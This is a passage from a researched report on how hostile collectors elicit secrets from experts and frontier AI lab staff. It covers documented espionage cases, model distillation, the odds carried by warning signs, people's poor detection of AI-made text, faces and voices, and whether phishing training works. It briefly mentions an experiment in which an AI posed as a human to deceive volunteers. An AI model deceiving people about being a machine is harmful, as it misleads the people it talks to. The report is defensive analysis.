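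Each approach also risks exposure, because any recipient may report it. If one approach in 1,000 exposed the cover company, and replacing it cost $5,000, exposure would add $5,000 to the cost of each useful disclosure, far more than all the other costs of the cheapest option combined. The real loss may be smaller, since the people behind Nimbus Hub and Foresight and Strategy kept recruiting after researchers exposed their websites. It could also be much larger if investigators traced a valuable source through the company.

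A government could easily afford $24,000 for an important fact. Lower costs would do more to make targets of people who know only minor things, such as a junior engineer or a contractor's assistant. A human recruiter might not have found them worth the trouble, but a collector has a reason to want their answers because minor facts can reveal more when combined.

### Professional secrets and supposed clients

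The chatbot experiments measured what people say about themselves, and experts could reveal either more or less about their work. Professionals may guard an employer's plans more closely than their own age or hobbies. But they may also be less protective of facts that aren't personal, especially if each one seems harmless.

People who ask a chatbot for advice have to describe their situation to get a useful answer, whereas in a consulting call the expert gives the advice, often for money, and the client can keep asking for more detail. Participants in the chatbot experiments knew they were talking to a machine, while a false client could claim to be a person. In the scam study the AI did pose as a person, but the volunteers weren't protecting anything, and the app they installed was harmless.

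These experiments also don't show whether an AI can recognize an important technical answer and ask the right follow-up question. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommended them mainly where follow-up questions aren't crucial. Models have improved a great deal since then and can draw on far more knowledge of most technical subjects than an ordinary recruiter can. An expert might well give a longer answer to an intelligent question about their own work, but researchers haven't tested this with people who have sensitive information to protect.

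## What AI lab staff know that an outsider would want

Staff at frontier AI labs know many things their employers would like to keep private, but only some of them matter for safety. A leaked launch date may cost the company money, while a description of a gap in its safeguards against misuse may enable an outsider to misuse the model.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who directs a Georgetown University research centre and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, sorts the labs' trade secrets into trained models, algorithms, data and hardware. These categories suit a discussion of intellectual property, but for safety it is more useful to ask what a stranger could do with each kind of answer.

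| What staff may know | Could it come out in conversation? | Does secrecy or publication serve safety better? |
|---|---|---|
| How safeguards work and where they fail | Yes | Publication of the general design, secrecy for the gaps |
| Weaknesses found and not yet fixed | Yes, in a sentence | Secrecy until there is a fix |
| Unpublished results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, sometimes with a yes or no | Publication of the overall result, secrecy for the working details |
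| Security arrangements for model weights | Yes, though the weights themselves could not | Secrecy, with outside audits |
| Training methods | Yes, the main idea at least | Depends on the method |
| Release plans | Yes, easily | Makes little difference |
| Who has access to what | Yes, easily | Secrecy for names, publication of the general rules |

These judgements are rough, and people in the field dispute several of them.

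### Where secrecy helps and where it doesn't

An engineer can usually explain at a conference how a filter works in general without helping anyone get past it. The filter's weaknesses are more sensitive. Outsiders can find some of them by trial and error on the public product, so secrecy mostly delays them, but a careless remark could remove that delay. Toner wants companies to explain publicly why they consider their precautions sufficient, perhaps leaving out especially sensitive details. Researchers who think outside reviewers find flaws faster than attackers do would want companies to disclose more.

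Software companies normally keep a new flaw secret until they have repaired it. This works less well for language models, because training a model to resist one trick often leaves it open to similar ones, and the flaw may never be fixed. Some researchers therefore favour earlier publication, so that other developers can check their own models. Companies could instead warn each other privately, but according to Toner, private conversations suggest that their lawyers advise limiting cooperation on security threats, for fear of antitrust liability.

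Labs also test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. A tester could reveal the result just by confirming a guess. Governments can't prepare for a capability they haven't heard of, so publishing the overall result probably serves safety better than keeping it secret. The test questions and the model's successful answers should stay secret because they may be close to instructions. Toner thinks results that bear directly on national security should go to the government, and she objects that companies now decide for themselves what to share, when and in what form. A company might reply that thieves could learn from an early announcement which model is worth stealing.

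Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes, so nobody can give them away over the phone. But an employee could describe how the company protects them, which would help someone planning a theft. Outsiders have good reason to want proof that the protection works, and an auditor can check this without publishing the details. Developers who release their weights publicly argue that weights shouldn't be secret at all, because openness lets more people study the models and find their faults.

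Training methods are probably the easiest valuable secrets to lose in conversation. Toner says that they can often be stated in a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently carry them to new employers in their heads. Every developer should have techniques that make models harder to misuse, but leaking a method that only makes models more capable could help a less careful company catch up, although people disagree about which companies are careful. In 2023, Google DeepMind told members of the US House of Representatives that it was rethinking how it published research because of concerns about China, according to The Washington Times (2024). Toner cautions that Chinese researchers are innovative, so secrecy may delay them less than its supporters hope.

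Release plans are mainly a commercial matter. A rival that hears of an early launch might cut its own safety tests short, but an announced date would give outside testers time to prepare.

Information about who has access to what is useful mainly for choosing whom to approach next. Job titles are often on LinkedIn anyway. A company can tell the public that several people must approve a sensitive action, as long as it doesn't name them.

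### Testers, suppliers and officials

People outside the labs also hold some of this knowledge. Toner describes auditors working on a company's premises under non-disclosure agreements. She also mentions small voluntary programmes, including at the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, through which companies and the US government share information on security and misuse. An outside evaluator who works for several labs may know unpublished results about all their models, which few lab employees would.

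Evaluators are also easier to approach under a professional pretext. A virologist whom a lab hires for two weeks to test a model probably has other clients and gets genuine consulting requests, and she may never have had the lab's security training. Her reputation as an independent expert also depends partly on talking about her work.

Suppliers of training data can infer a lab's priorities from what it orders, and they may also hold the data itself. In April 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs, and took four terabytes without needing to persuade anyone at a lab to talk. Toner says much of that data could probably be used to train advanced models.

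### Three answers about one delay

Suppose that an invented lab tests its next model, finds that it could help someone make a biological weapon, and quietly postpones the launch from March to June. Three people then answer ordinary questions:

- The virologist declines an invitation to speak in April, explaining that a two-week testing contract has turned into three months.
- A sales manager at a cloud computing company tells a market researcher that spring will be quiet because an AI customer has moved a large booking to June.
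- A recruiter tells a job candidate that the lab urgently needs people to review suspicious biology requests.

None of them mentions the test result, and the recruiter and the sales manager probably don't know it. Each answer has plenty of innocent explanations, such as that the virologist may be slow.

A collector who hears all three can do better. Say the collector starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that a bad biology result has delayed the launch, which is odds of 1 to 19. Say also that each answer is four times as likely if the suspicion is right as if it is wrong. Each answer then multiplies the odds by four:

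| Answers heard | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Two | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| Three | 64 to 19 | 77% |

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent once we know whether the suspicion is right, but they might not be. A chip shortage could have delayed the launch, which would explain both the virologist's longer contract and the customer's new booking. The two answers together would then be only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

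The collector also has to find these three people among thousands and know that their answers belong together. That takes some knowledge of who works for whom, so this information is worth protecting even though it looks trivial. If the lab had already published the test result, the three answers would reveal little more than a new launch date.

### Attacks on AI company staff

The best-documented attacks on lab staff were attempts to break into their computers. Proofpoint reported that in May 2024 a hacking group sent malware to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, the hackers used a free email account, posed as someone having trouble with an AI tool at work, and attached a file that supposedly described the problem.

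Proofpoint did not name the organization. That October, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent OpenAI employees customer support emails with malware attached. Proofpoint had used nearly the same name for its group, so these were probably the same attacks or the same campaign. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, reports that OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails before they reached staff's work accounts. Proofpoint had some evidence that the hackers spoke Chinese but could not confidently connect the attacks to a particular state objective. China's government has repeatedly denied such accusations.

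The pretext suited the targets, since people who build a product expect complaints about it. The hackers used it to try to get someone to open a file, and there are no reports that they asked the staff about their work.

*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a China-aligned group impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee in autumn 2026. In one case the hackers invited recipients to join an AI policy advisory committee, according to *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* (Woollacott, 2026). *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the targets as US policy researchers and says the hackers then tried to enter their cloud accounts. Lab staff weren't the targets, but people who correspond with a lab may have its confidential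 drafts and emails in their accounts.

Impostors also apply for jobs at the labs. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they joined (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). An applicant with a false identity could be a spy or someone who wants a salary and couldn't get the job under their own name.

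### Two engineers

The most serious public allegations concern people who already worked for AI companies. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent. According to the complaint, as summarized in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, plugged into a television and concealed in toilet paper. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend those meetings.

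Investigators later found dozens of recordings, and prosecutors say many may contain trade secrets (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Alfozan had allegedly sorted AI-generated transcripts by date and content. Prosecutors also say he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). In October, before the last of these allegations became public, OpenAI said it saw no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

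According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors also allege that a member of the Saudi royal family exchanged WhatsApp messages with Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026 and repeatedly urged him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. An honest recruiter for a Saudi AI company might have written much the same messages, and the ones that ABC News quotes don't mention recordings. If prosecutors prove that the job offer and the recorder were connected, this would be the clearest public case of recruitment inside a frontier AI lab. But a hidden recorder collects what people say to their colleagues, without anyone having to be persuaded to talk to an outsider.

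Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His lawyer says he has complied with the conditions and won't flee.

The other engineer, Linwei Ding, copied large amounts of confidential material from his employer, Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. In January 2026, he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that, according to the indictment, he uploaded hundreds of files to a personal account. Within weeks of the first uploads, a young Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer. He also founded his own company in China. According to the Justice Department,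 he wrote in an application to a talent programme that his company's product would help China match international computing infrastructure.

Ding received the job offer after he had begun copying the files, so the published sequence doesn't suggest that a recruiter talked him into it, though the two may have been in contact earlier. He wanted to build a business and the files would help, so he didn't need someone posing as a consultant to ask for them.

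These cases are fairly new. In The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*, published while Christopher Wray was FBI director, an official said that talent was one of the things adversaries most wanted from the American AI industry and that the bureau had not yet brought any AI-related cases to court.

### Honeytrap stories

A honeytrap is an intelligence approach through romance or sex. Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* retells an investigation by The Times of London that popularized the idea in the technology industry. James Mulvenon, who advises companies on investing in China, said he had received many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young, attractive Chinese women. He also described two women who tried to enter a conference on investment risks and knew a great deal about it. An unnamed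 former intelligence officer told The Times about a Russian woman who had married an American aerospace engineer to spy.

Mulvenon has studied espionage for three decades, so his suspicions deserve some weight. But fraudsters send many messages like the ones he received, and the story of the marriage comes from an anonymous source. None of the examples involves a frontier AI lab.

AI lab staff often know things their employer hasn't published, such as how a model was trained, which experiments failed, how much computing power the lab plans to use, and who has access to model weights. Failed experiments can be useful to a competitor because they show which approaches to avoid. Someone posing as a recruiter, consultant or researcher could ask different employees about small details and combine the answers, so no single employee would need to reveal an obvious secret.

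### No public case of elicitation from a lab

No well-documented public case shows someone using elicitation to get safety-relevant knowledge from a frontier AI lab. The nearest cases involve malware, copied files, an alleged recorder and false job applications. The fake headhunting firm Dustrategy advertised an "AI researcher" placement, but that doesn't establish that anyone approached a lab employee. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI exposed details of how the company developed its technology, but Toner describes an attacker who got into its internal messaging, which isn't elicitation.

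This is less reassuring than it may sound, because elicitation often goes unnoticed. A lab that discovered such a conversation would have little reason to announce it, especially just before selling shares. Recruiters have succeeded with soldiers and officials, and lab staff have knowledge at least as valuable to some governments, so it would be surprising if nobody had tried to get it. But the public record doesn't show how often anyone has tried, or whether they learned anything important.

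### How well the labs protect what they know

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, is the main analysis of how to protect model weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them and proposes five levels of security for increasingly capable attackers. RAND also published a shorter playbook based on the work. According to Toner's summary of the report, companies could fix many things immediately but would need large, sustained investment to resist the most sophisticated attackers. A lab that followed all the advice on storing weights could still lose a training method if an employee described it to someone over dinner.

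The founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, told The Washington Times in 2024 that they had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. They described researchers working on laptops in cafés, and a security official who thought China had not stolen his lab's work because no comparable Chinese model had appeared. They pointed out that China could have stolen the work without revealing it.

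Edouard Harris, a founder of Gladstone, claimed that AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the article includes no example. Gladstone wouldn't say which labs had which problems, to protect its sources, so the labs could not easily respond and outsiders could not check the claims. The State Department, which had coordinated with the firm, said the findings did not necessarily represent the government's views. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously.

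In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the company say that anyone with access to its main code repository could see technical details of many projects they didn't work on. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged spies, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main one doesn't contain model weights.

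Internal openness also makes elicitation easier. If every engineer can read about every project, a collector can approach whoever is easiest to talk to. If only twelve people know about a project, the collector has to find one of them, and an investigator who learns of a leak has only twelve people to question. However, restricting access also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice mistakes, including mistakes about safety. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that because of competition, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

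The labs have nevertheless tightened their precautions. In August 2026, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Constantin's summary of a Financial Times report describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles at OpenAI, and a Meta building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. It also requires several people to approve access to core datasets, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Google has used a system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious document access by employees.

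Ma cites figures from the data company Revelio Labs on counterintelligence hiring. Anthropic hired nine people in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The increases reflect concern, and perhaps a growing number of incidents, but fast-growing companies also hire more people in every role.

Most of these measures control access to rooms and files, so they don't stop an employee from describing his work to a friendly stranger. Staff training is the exception. OpenAI reportedly warns employees about sexual approaches by spies (dpa-AFX, *Presse*, 2026), and The Korea Daily mentions briefings based on old Russian operations against American diplomats. A story about champagne in a hotel room may help staff remember the briefing, but it could also leave them less alert to a routine email about a consulting call.

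Toner suggests that Congress clarify how far companies may vet and monitor staff, because state employment laws may discourage them from doing so. She also warns against treating foreign nationals as suspects in general, since American AI depends heavily on them.

### Learning from the model instead

Someone who wants a lab's technical knowledge can also question its models. Distillation uses a strong AI model's outputs to improve a weaker one, now often by training the weaker model on the stronger one's answers. Labs do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Competitors who do it with a lab's models usually break its terms of service.

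According to Toner, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its models. In a 2026 alert, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said leading Chinese AI companies had systematically mined American models since 2024. OODA Loop's *U.S. agencies say top Chinese AI companies systematically copied American models* notes that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this but did not claim that its intelligence services took part.

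For a company that wants to build a better model, querying a lab's model has large advantages over eliciting information from its staff. The model is available at any hour, the company doesn't have to invent a consultancy, and it can check whether the answers improve its own system, which is much harder to do with an engineer's remark about an unpublished method.

Distillation can't reproduce a model outright, and Toner thinks it is probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones. Public evidence doesn't establish how much it helps them. Distillation is also hard to stop without inconveniencing ordinary customers, whose heavy use may look similar.

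People can test a public model's safeguards by making requests and seeing which it refuses. But they can't get reliable information from its answers about unreleased models, unpublished test results or weaknesses that only the lab's staff have found. To learn about those, an outsider needs access to the lab's files or to someone who knows.

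## Whether people can tell a hostile approach from an honest one

An engineer who receives a consulting offer has little to judge it by except the message and what turns up online about the sender. Several security services publish warning signs, and CSIS has one of the longest lists. In recruiters' profiles, the signs include an attractive person in a standard business setting, a face too young for the job title, a very common name, and a picture that a reverse image search can trace. In job advertisements, they include spelling mistakes, generic descriptions, "expert" posts that need little experience, and an interest in the applicant's contacts. The company may have a short history, no physical address and a website with broken links. It may promise more money for non-public information, or pay from accounts with no clear connection to the firm.

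Spelling mistakes, stock photographs and thin websites are surface signs, which a sender can fix without changing the rest of the approach. An offer of extra pay for non-public information is a structural sign because it follows from what the sender wants.

### Surface signs

AI has made the surface signs of a hostile approach much easier to remove. The law firm Steptoe, summarizing a 2026 video by the FBI counterintelligence official Roman Rozhavsky, warns that fraudulent companies and their messages often appear credible and "linguistically flawless". An operator can use a chatbot to correct spelling and an image generator to create a face that looks old enough for a senior partner.

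Operators still make mistakes. In July 2026, the fake firm's English staff page included a Chinese job title. Obvious mistakes are worth noticing, but their absence is now very weak evidence that an approach is honest. People who have learned to look for bad English may even trust a fluent message too much.

Honest senders have these faults too. A two-person consultancy may have a poor website and no office, and a researcher writing in a third language will make mistakes. If hostile senders polish their messages with AI more often than honest ones do, clumsy English could become weak evidence that a sender is honest.

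Shared contacts offer little reassurance. CSIS warns that recruiters add contacts, many of them mutual friends, to make a profile look legitimate. Button, Shepherd and Jung (2025), in *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK*, surveyed 2,000 professionals and found that about a quarter either don't check connection requests or accept them despite risky features. Some connect with everyone who asks. If five colleagues each had an independent one-in-four chance of accepting a fake profile, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one of them would accept it.

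### Structural signs

AI can't remove a structural sign unless the sender gives up something useful. But honest senders often have their own reasons for doing the same thing:

| Sign | Why a collector does it | Honest contacts that do it too |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't name the client | The true name would end the conversation | Expert networks and recruiters, routinely |
| Moves early to a private app | The original site could close the account | Many consultants, for convenience |
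| Offers a high rate for vague work | A precise brief would reveal the client's interests too soon | Expert networks, for calls; employers, less often |
| Asks about the person's contacts | Contacts are possible sources | Recruiters who want referrals, and reporters |
| Pays from an unrelated account | This hides who is paying | A few small or disorganized firms |
| Pays more for non-public material | This is the purpose of the approach | Almost none, apart from unscrupulous investors and competitors |

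The early signs, near the top of the table, are weak evidence of a hostile approach. The much stronger signs near the bottom may not appear until the recipient has already done some work.

To help people tell ordinary hiring messages from ones like Nimbus Hub's, OpenAI says legitimate outreach usually involves slower screening, a clear role title, verifiable details about the employer, reasonable pay and a link to a real job posting. This describes a company filling a permanent post fairly well, but it fits expert networks badly, because a client who wants an hour with a specialist this week has no job to post and no reason to screen slowly. Someone who applied OpenAI's test to consulting calls would therefore suspect most of the honest ones.

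### What one warning sign is worth

Suppose an expert receives 200 professional approaches a year, one of which is hostile, and a particular warning sign appears in 80 per cent of hostile approaches and 5 per cent of honest ones. That sign would be very good, probably much better than an unnamed client.

On average, the sign will appear in 0.8 hostile approaches a year and in about ten honest ones (5 per cent of 199). The chance that an approach with the sign is hostile is therefore 0.8 divided by 10.75, or about 7 per cent. This is roughly 15 times the chance for an approach before the sign is taken into account, but the approach is still probably honest.

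A second sign with the same rates helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Both signs would then appear in 64 per cent of hostile approaches (80 per cent of 80 per cent) but only 0.25 per cent of honest ones, and the chance that an approach with both signs is hostile rises to 56 per cent.

| What the recipient has noticed | Hostile approaches a year | Honest approaches a year | Chance that it is hostile |
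|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| One sign | 0.8 | 9.95 | 7% |
| Two independent signs | 0.64 | 0.50 | 56% |
| Two signs that usually go together | 0.64 | 4.98 | 11% |
| One sign that honest senders almost never show | 0.5 | 0.2 | 72% |

Signs are rarely independent, though. An expert network withholds its client's name, pays well by the hour and prefers to talk by phone because of the kind of business it is. Once a recipient has noticed the unnamed client, the high rate adds little information. If half of the honest senders who show the first sign also show the second, as in the fourth row of the table, the second sign raises the chance of hostility only from 7 to 11 per cent.

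The last row shows a hypothetical sign that appears in half of hostile approaches but only one honest approach in a thousand, as an offer of extra pay for non-public material might. It is stronger evidence than two ordinary signs together, even though it appears in fewer hostile approaches. Counting warning signs is a poor method because five that are common in honest approaches can mean less than one that is rare in them.

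All these rates are invented, since nobody has published how often honest recruiters and networks show each sign. The results also depend heavily on who the recipient is. For someone with a clearance who has just advertised that they want work, it is conceivable that one approach in 20 is hostile, and the first sign alone would then raise the chance to 46 per cent. As a rough real comparison, DCSA considers about one in seven of the contacts reported by American defence contractors credible.

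A 7 per cent chance of dealing with a foreign intelligence service justifies a phone call to check, but is much too low to justify treating the sender as a spy.

### Recognizing AI-made text, faces and voices

AI authorship would be weak evidence that a message is hostile, because honest recruiters also use chatbots. If 0.5 per cent of messages were hostile, and AI wrote all of those and half of the honest ones, a message that the recipient correctly recognized as AI-written would have about a 1 per cent chance of being hostile.

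Most people can't reliably recognize AI-written text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of whether people can tell AI-made content from human work. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly better than guessing. Security professionals who judged phishing-related material were right 57 per cent of the time. But many of the studies had only a handful of judges, so even a good score might not count as clearly better than guessing. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme recognized AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy.

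Experience may explain such exceptions. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-written self-presentations, the kind of text a fake profile needs, and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In other research, training raised accuracy to only about 55 per cent, but people who used language models for writing every day did much better. Staff at a frontier AI lab might therefore notice AI-written text that a retired diplomat would miss. Operators can also try to disguise such text. OpenAI has seen people running influence campaigns ask for text without em dashes, or in the style of a human journalist.

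People seem better at spotting an AI when they know one might be involved, but those who receive consulting offers get no such warning. In one study that Ramos reviewed, participants chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. Those told beforehand that it might be an AI judged correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who weren't told. The study had only 21 participants, but in the week-long experiment on romance scams, most volunteers also picked out the AI once they knew there was one.

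Synthetic faces are even harder to detect. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people real and synthetic faces one at a time. Ordinary viewers correctly identified 30 or 31 per cent of the synthetic faces, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. People with exceptional face recognition skills identified 41 per cent.

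Other participants first had about five minutes of training in spotting faults such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Ordinary viewers then identified 51 per cent of the synthetic faces and exceptional viewers 64 per cent, but the ordinary viewers were still no better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones. The training also depends on faults that newer image generators may not produce.

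People do slightly better with voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*) cloned the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each. Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought both were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. Other listeners judged whether a single voice was real, and recognized 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and longer ones were easier to judge. A half-hour call would give a listener more to notice, but someone busy answering questions may not be listening for signs of a clone.

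Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that clones can sound as real as human voices. They first removed audible faults from all their recordings. A careful impostor could do the same with a voicemail, but less easily in live conversation. Participants in these studies were judging strangers' voices, and people may find it easier to spot a bad copy of a colleague they talk to every week.

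*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people might overrate their skill because they remember their correct guesses and often never learn when they were fooled. The same could easily be true of hostile approaches. Someone who has reported three crude fake recruiters knows about those three but has no way of counting the convincing ones they missed.

### Whether training helps

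The largest experiments on teaching people to recognize hostile messages are about phishing. An employer can send staff a harmless fake phishing message, count who clicks, and show a training page to those who do.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organization, who were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of training or to none. Trained staff failed the phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The subject of the email mattered far more. Under 2 per cent of staff clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once.

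The organization also required a yearly security course, and staff who had just completed it did no better than those who were overdue. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. Staff who completed an interactive version of the training were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish optional training may be more careful to begin with.

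Other large trials had similar results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that this kind of training could make people more susceptible. A later experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary, emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well, so the benefit probably came more from the reminder than from what the training taught.

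Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm and found that training had no significant effect on whether they clicked on phishing emails or reported them. Only 462 of the employees had no training, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. Seven per cent clicked on emails that were easy to detect and 15 per cent on those that were hard to detect. The hard emails had few visible faults and resembled the messages staff normally received, as would a well-prepared consulting offer.

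*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports the best result in favour of training. At a company with more than 1,300 employees, susceptibility to phishing fell by 52 per cent within six to eight months when staff received regular fake emails with immediate feedback. The researchers concede that their design did not fully rule out other explanations. Ho and colleagues note that failure rates can also fall because later test emails are easier, which only a comparison with untrained staff can rule out. Still, frequent practice probably has some effect, and it could work better than an annual course.

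The content of the training page may matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 test campaigns that a university ran between 2016 and 2020. It estimates that clicking on one fake email and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that marked the email's suspicious features slightly strengthened this effect. Pages that urged people to report such messages, or that used emotion or simple rules of thumb, largely removed it. The estimates rely on statistical adjustment rather than random assignment, so they are less secure than Ho's. They suggest that a list of warning signs may be one of the less useful things to teach.

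Elicitation is harder than phishing to train for and to test. Clicking on a fake link is plainly a mistake, so a phishing test can show the training page immediately. Replying to a consultancy is normal, and someone who does may not learn for months, if ever, that the client was fake. An employer could send staff fake consulting offers and count who reports them, but it would have to decide what counts as failing. The closest laboratory evidence is the experiment in which brief advice about resisting an interviewer made no difference.

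### Think Before You Link

Britain's main campaign against fake recruiters has run since 2021. The Government Security Profession's *Think before you link to the civil service and beyond* (2021) reports that a short LinkedIn advertisement appeared on screen nearly a quarter of a million times and was viewed more than 85,000 times. These figures measure the campaign's reach, and someone who watched the advertisement can still accept every connection request.

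The campaign asks people to recognise malicious profiles, realise the threat they pose, report them and remove them. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which now runs the campaign, tells participating organisations to collect baseline figures and hold surveys or focus groups afterwards. Some organisations may well have useful results, but NPSA does not appear to have published an evaluation of whether the campaign changed people's behaviour.

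The University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* (2025), a press release about Button and colleagues' survey, comes closest to answering this question. It concludes that the "self-policing approach" promoted by many agencies isn't working well, because one in four professionals is unprepared. More than half of respondents weren't confident they could spot a fake profile, and 22 per cent didn't understand what counts as confidential information.

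The survey can't show whether the campaign failed, because it has no figures from before 2021. The share of unprepared people might have been higher without the campaign. The study also covers only the connection request, and accepting one does little harm if the person later ignores the messages.

Lack of awareness may not be the main problem. The University of Portsmouth (2022) described a survey of 1,000 professionals in which 64 per cent named economic espionage as a motive for fake profiles and 80 per cent named fraud. Many respondents already knew that spies do this, but they may still not suspect a particular recruiter who has just praised their work.

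### Checking who the sender is

Some precautions work just as well when the recipient notices nothing wrong. The best one against an impostor is to contact the supposed sender's institution, using an address or phone number found independently of the message, and ask whether that person really wrote it.

Calling the supposed sender on an independently found number works against cloned voices, swapped faces, forged addresses and perfect prose, because none of them affects what the real person says. It exposed the false commission from 38 North. A video call with the sender is much weaker evidence, as is an email that the sender offers as proof. The first search result is a risky source for the number because it could be a copy of the institution's site. An old email, a printed programme or a colleague who has known the person for years is safer.

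A phone call can confirm who is writing but not who will read the answer, so the check fails when the institution is itself the cover. Anyone who phoned RiverMerge Strategies on the number it advertised would presumably have heard that the recruiter worked there. The check also fails when the institution is genuine but somebody else is behind the request, as with the two headhunters whom MI5 named and the university that invited the GE engineer.

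### Asking who the client is

CSIS advises people who doubt an employer to demand more information, and warns that a company that can't provide basic details may be fake. Recipients can also ask an intermediary for details about its client and, if it names one, contact that client independently to ask whether it commissioned the work.

Asking who the client is stops lazy operators and forces others to invent a client whom someone can check. It won't stop an operator who has prepared a second cover company, or a contractor who believes a false story about the client. A refusal alone means little, because honest expert networks refuse too. Those networks could still say whether they have verified the client's identity and whether the client is acting for a government. A dishonest client would lie to the network, but the network would be more likely than an engineer to catch the lie.

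An expert can also decide in advance how to respond to a refusal to name the client. For instance, they might accept unnamed clients for questions about the general market but turn them down for anything that touches an employer's work. This rule will lose them some honest business, but they won't have to guess during a pleasant conversation whether the client is a spy.

### Answering only from published material

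The harbour engineer could send the consultancy the ministry's published investment plan and decline to guess which port will come first. This protects non-public information without requiring the engineer to identify the client. The same approach would have worked fairly well against Kimsuky's questions about sanctions, since the hackers would have received only a list of published sources.

Sharing only published information is harder than it sounds, particularly in conversation. An expert who says which of five published estimates is the most reliable reveals a judgement that may not be published anywhere. A caller can also state a guess and wait for the expert to correct it, and people often misjudge what they have disclosed. It is easier in writing, where the expert can attach a source to every statement and delete those that have none.

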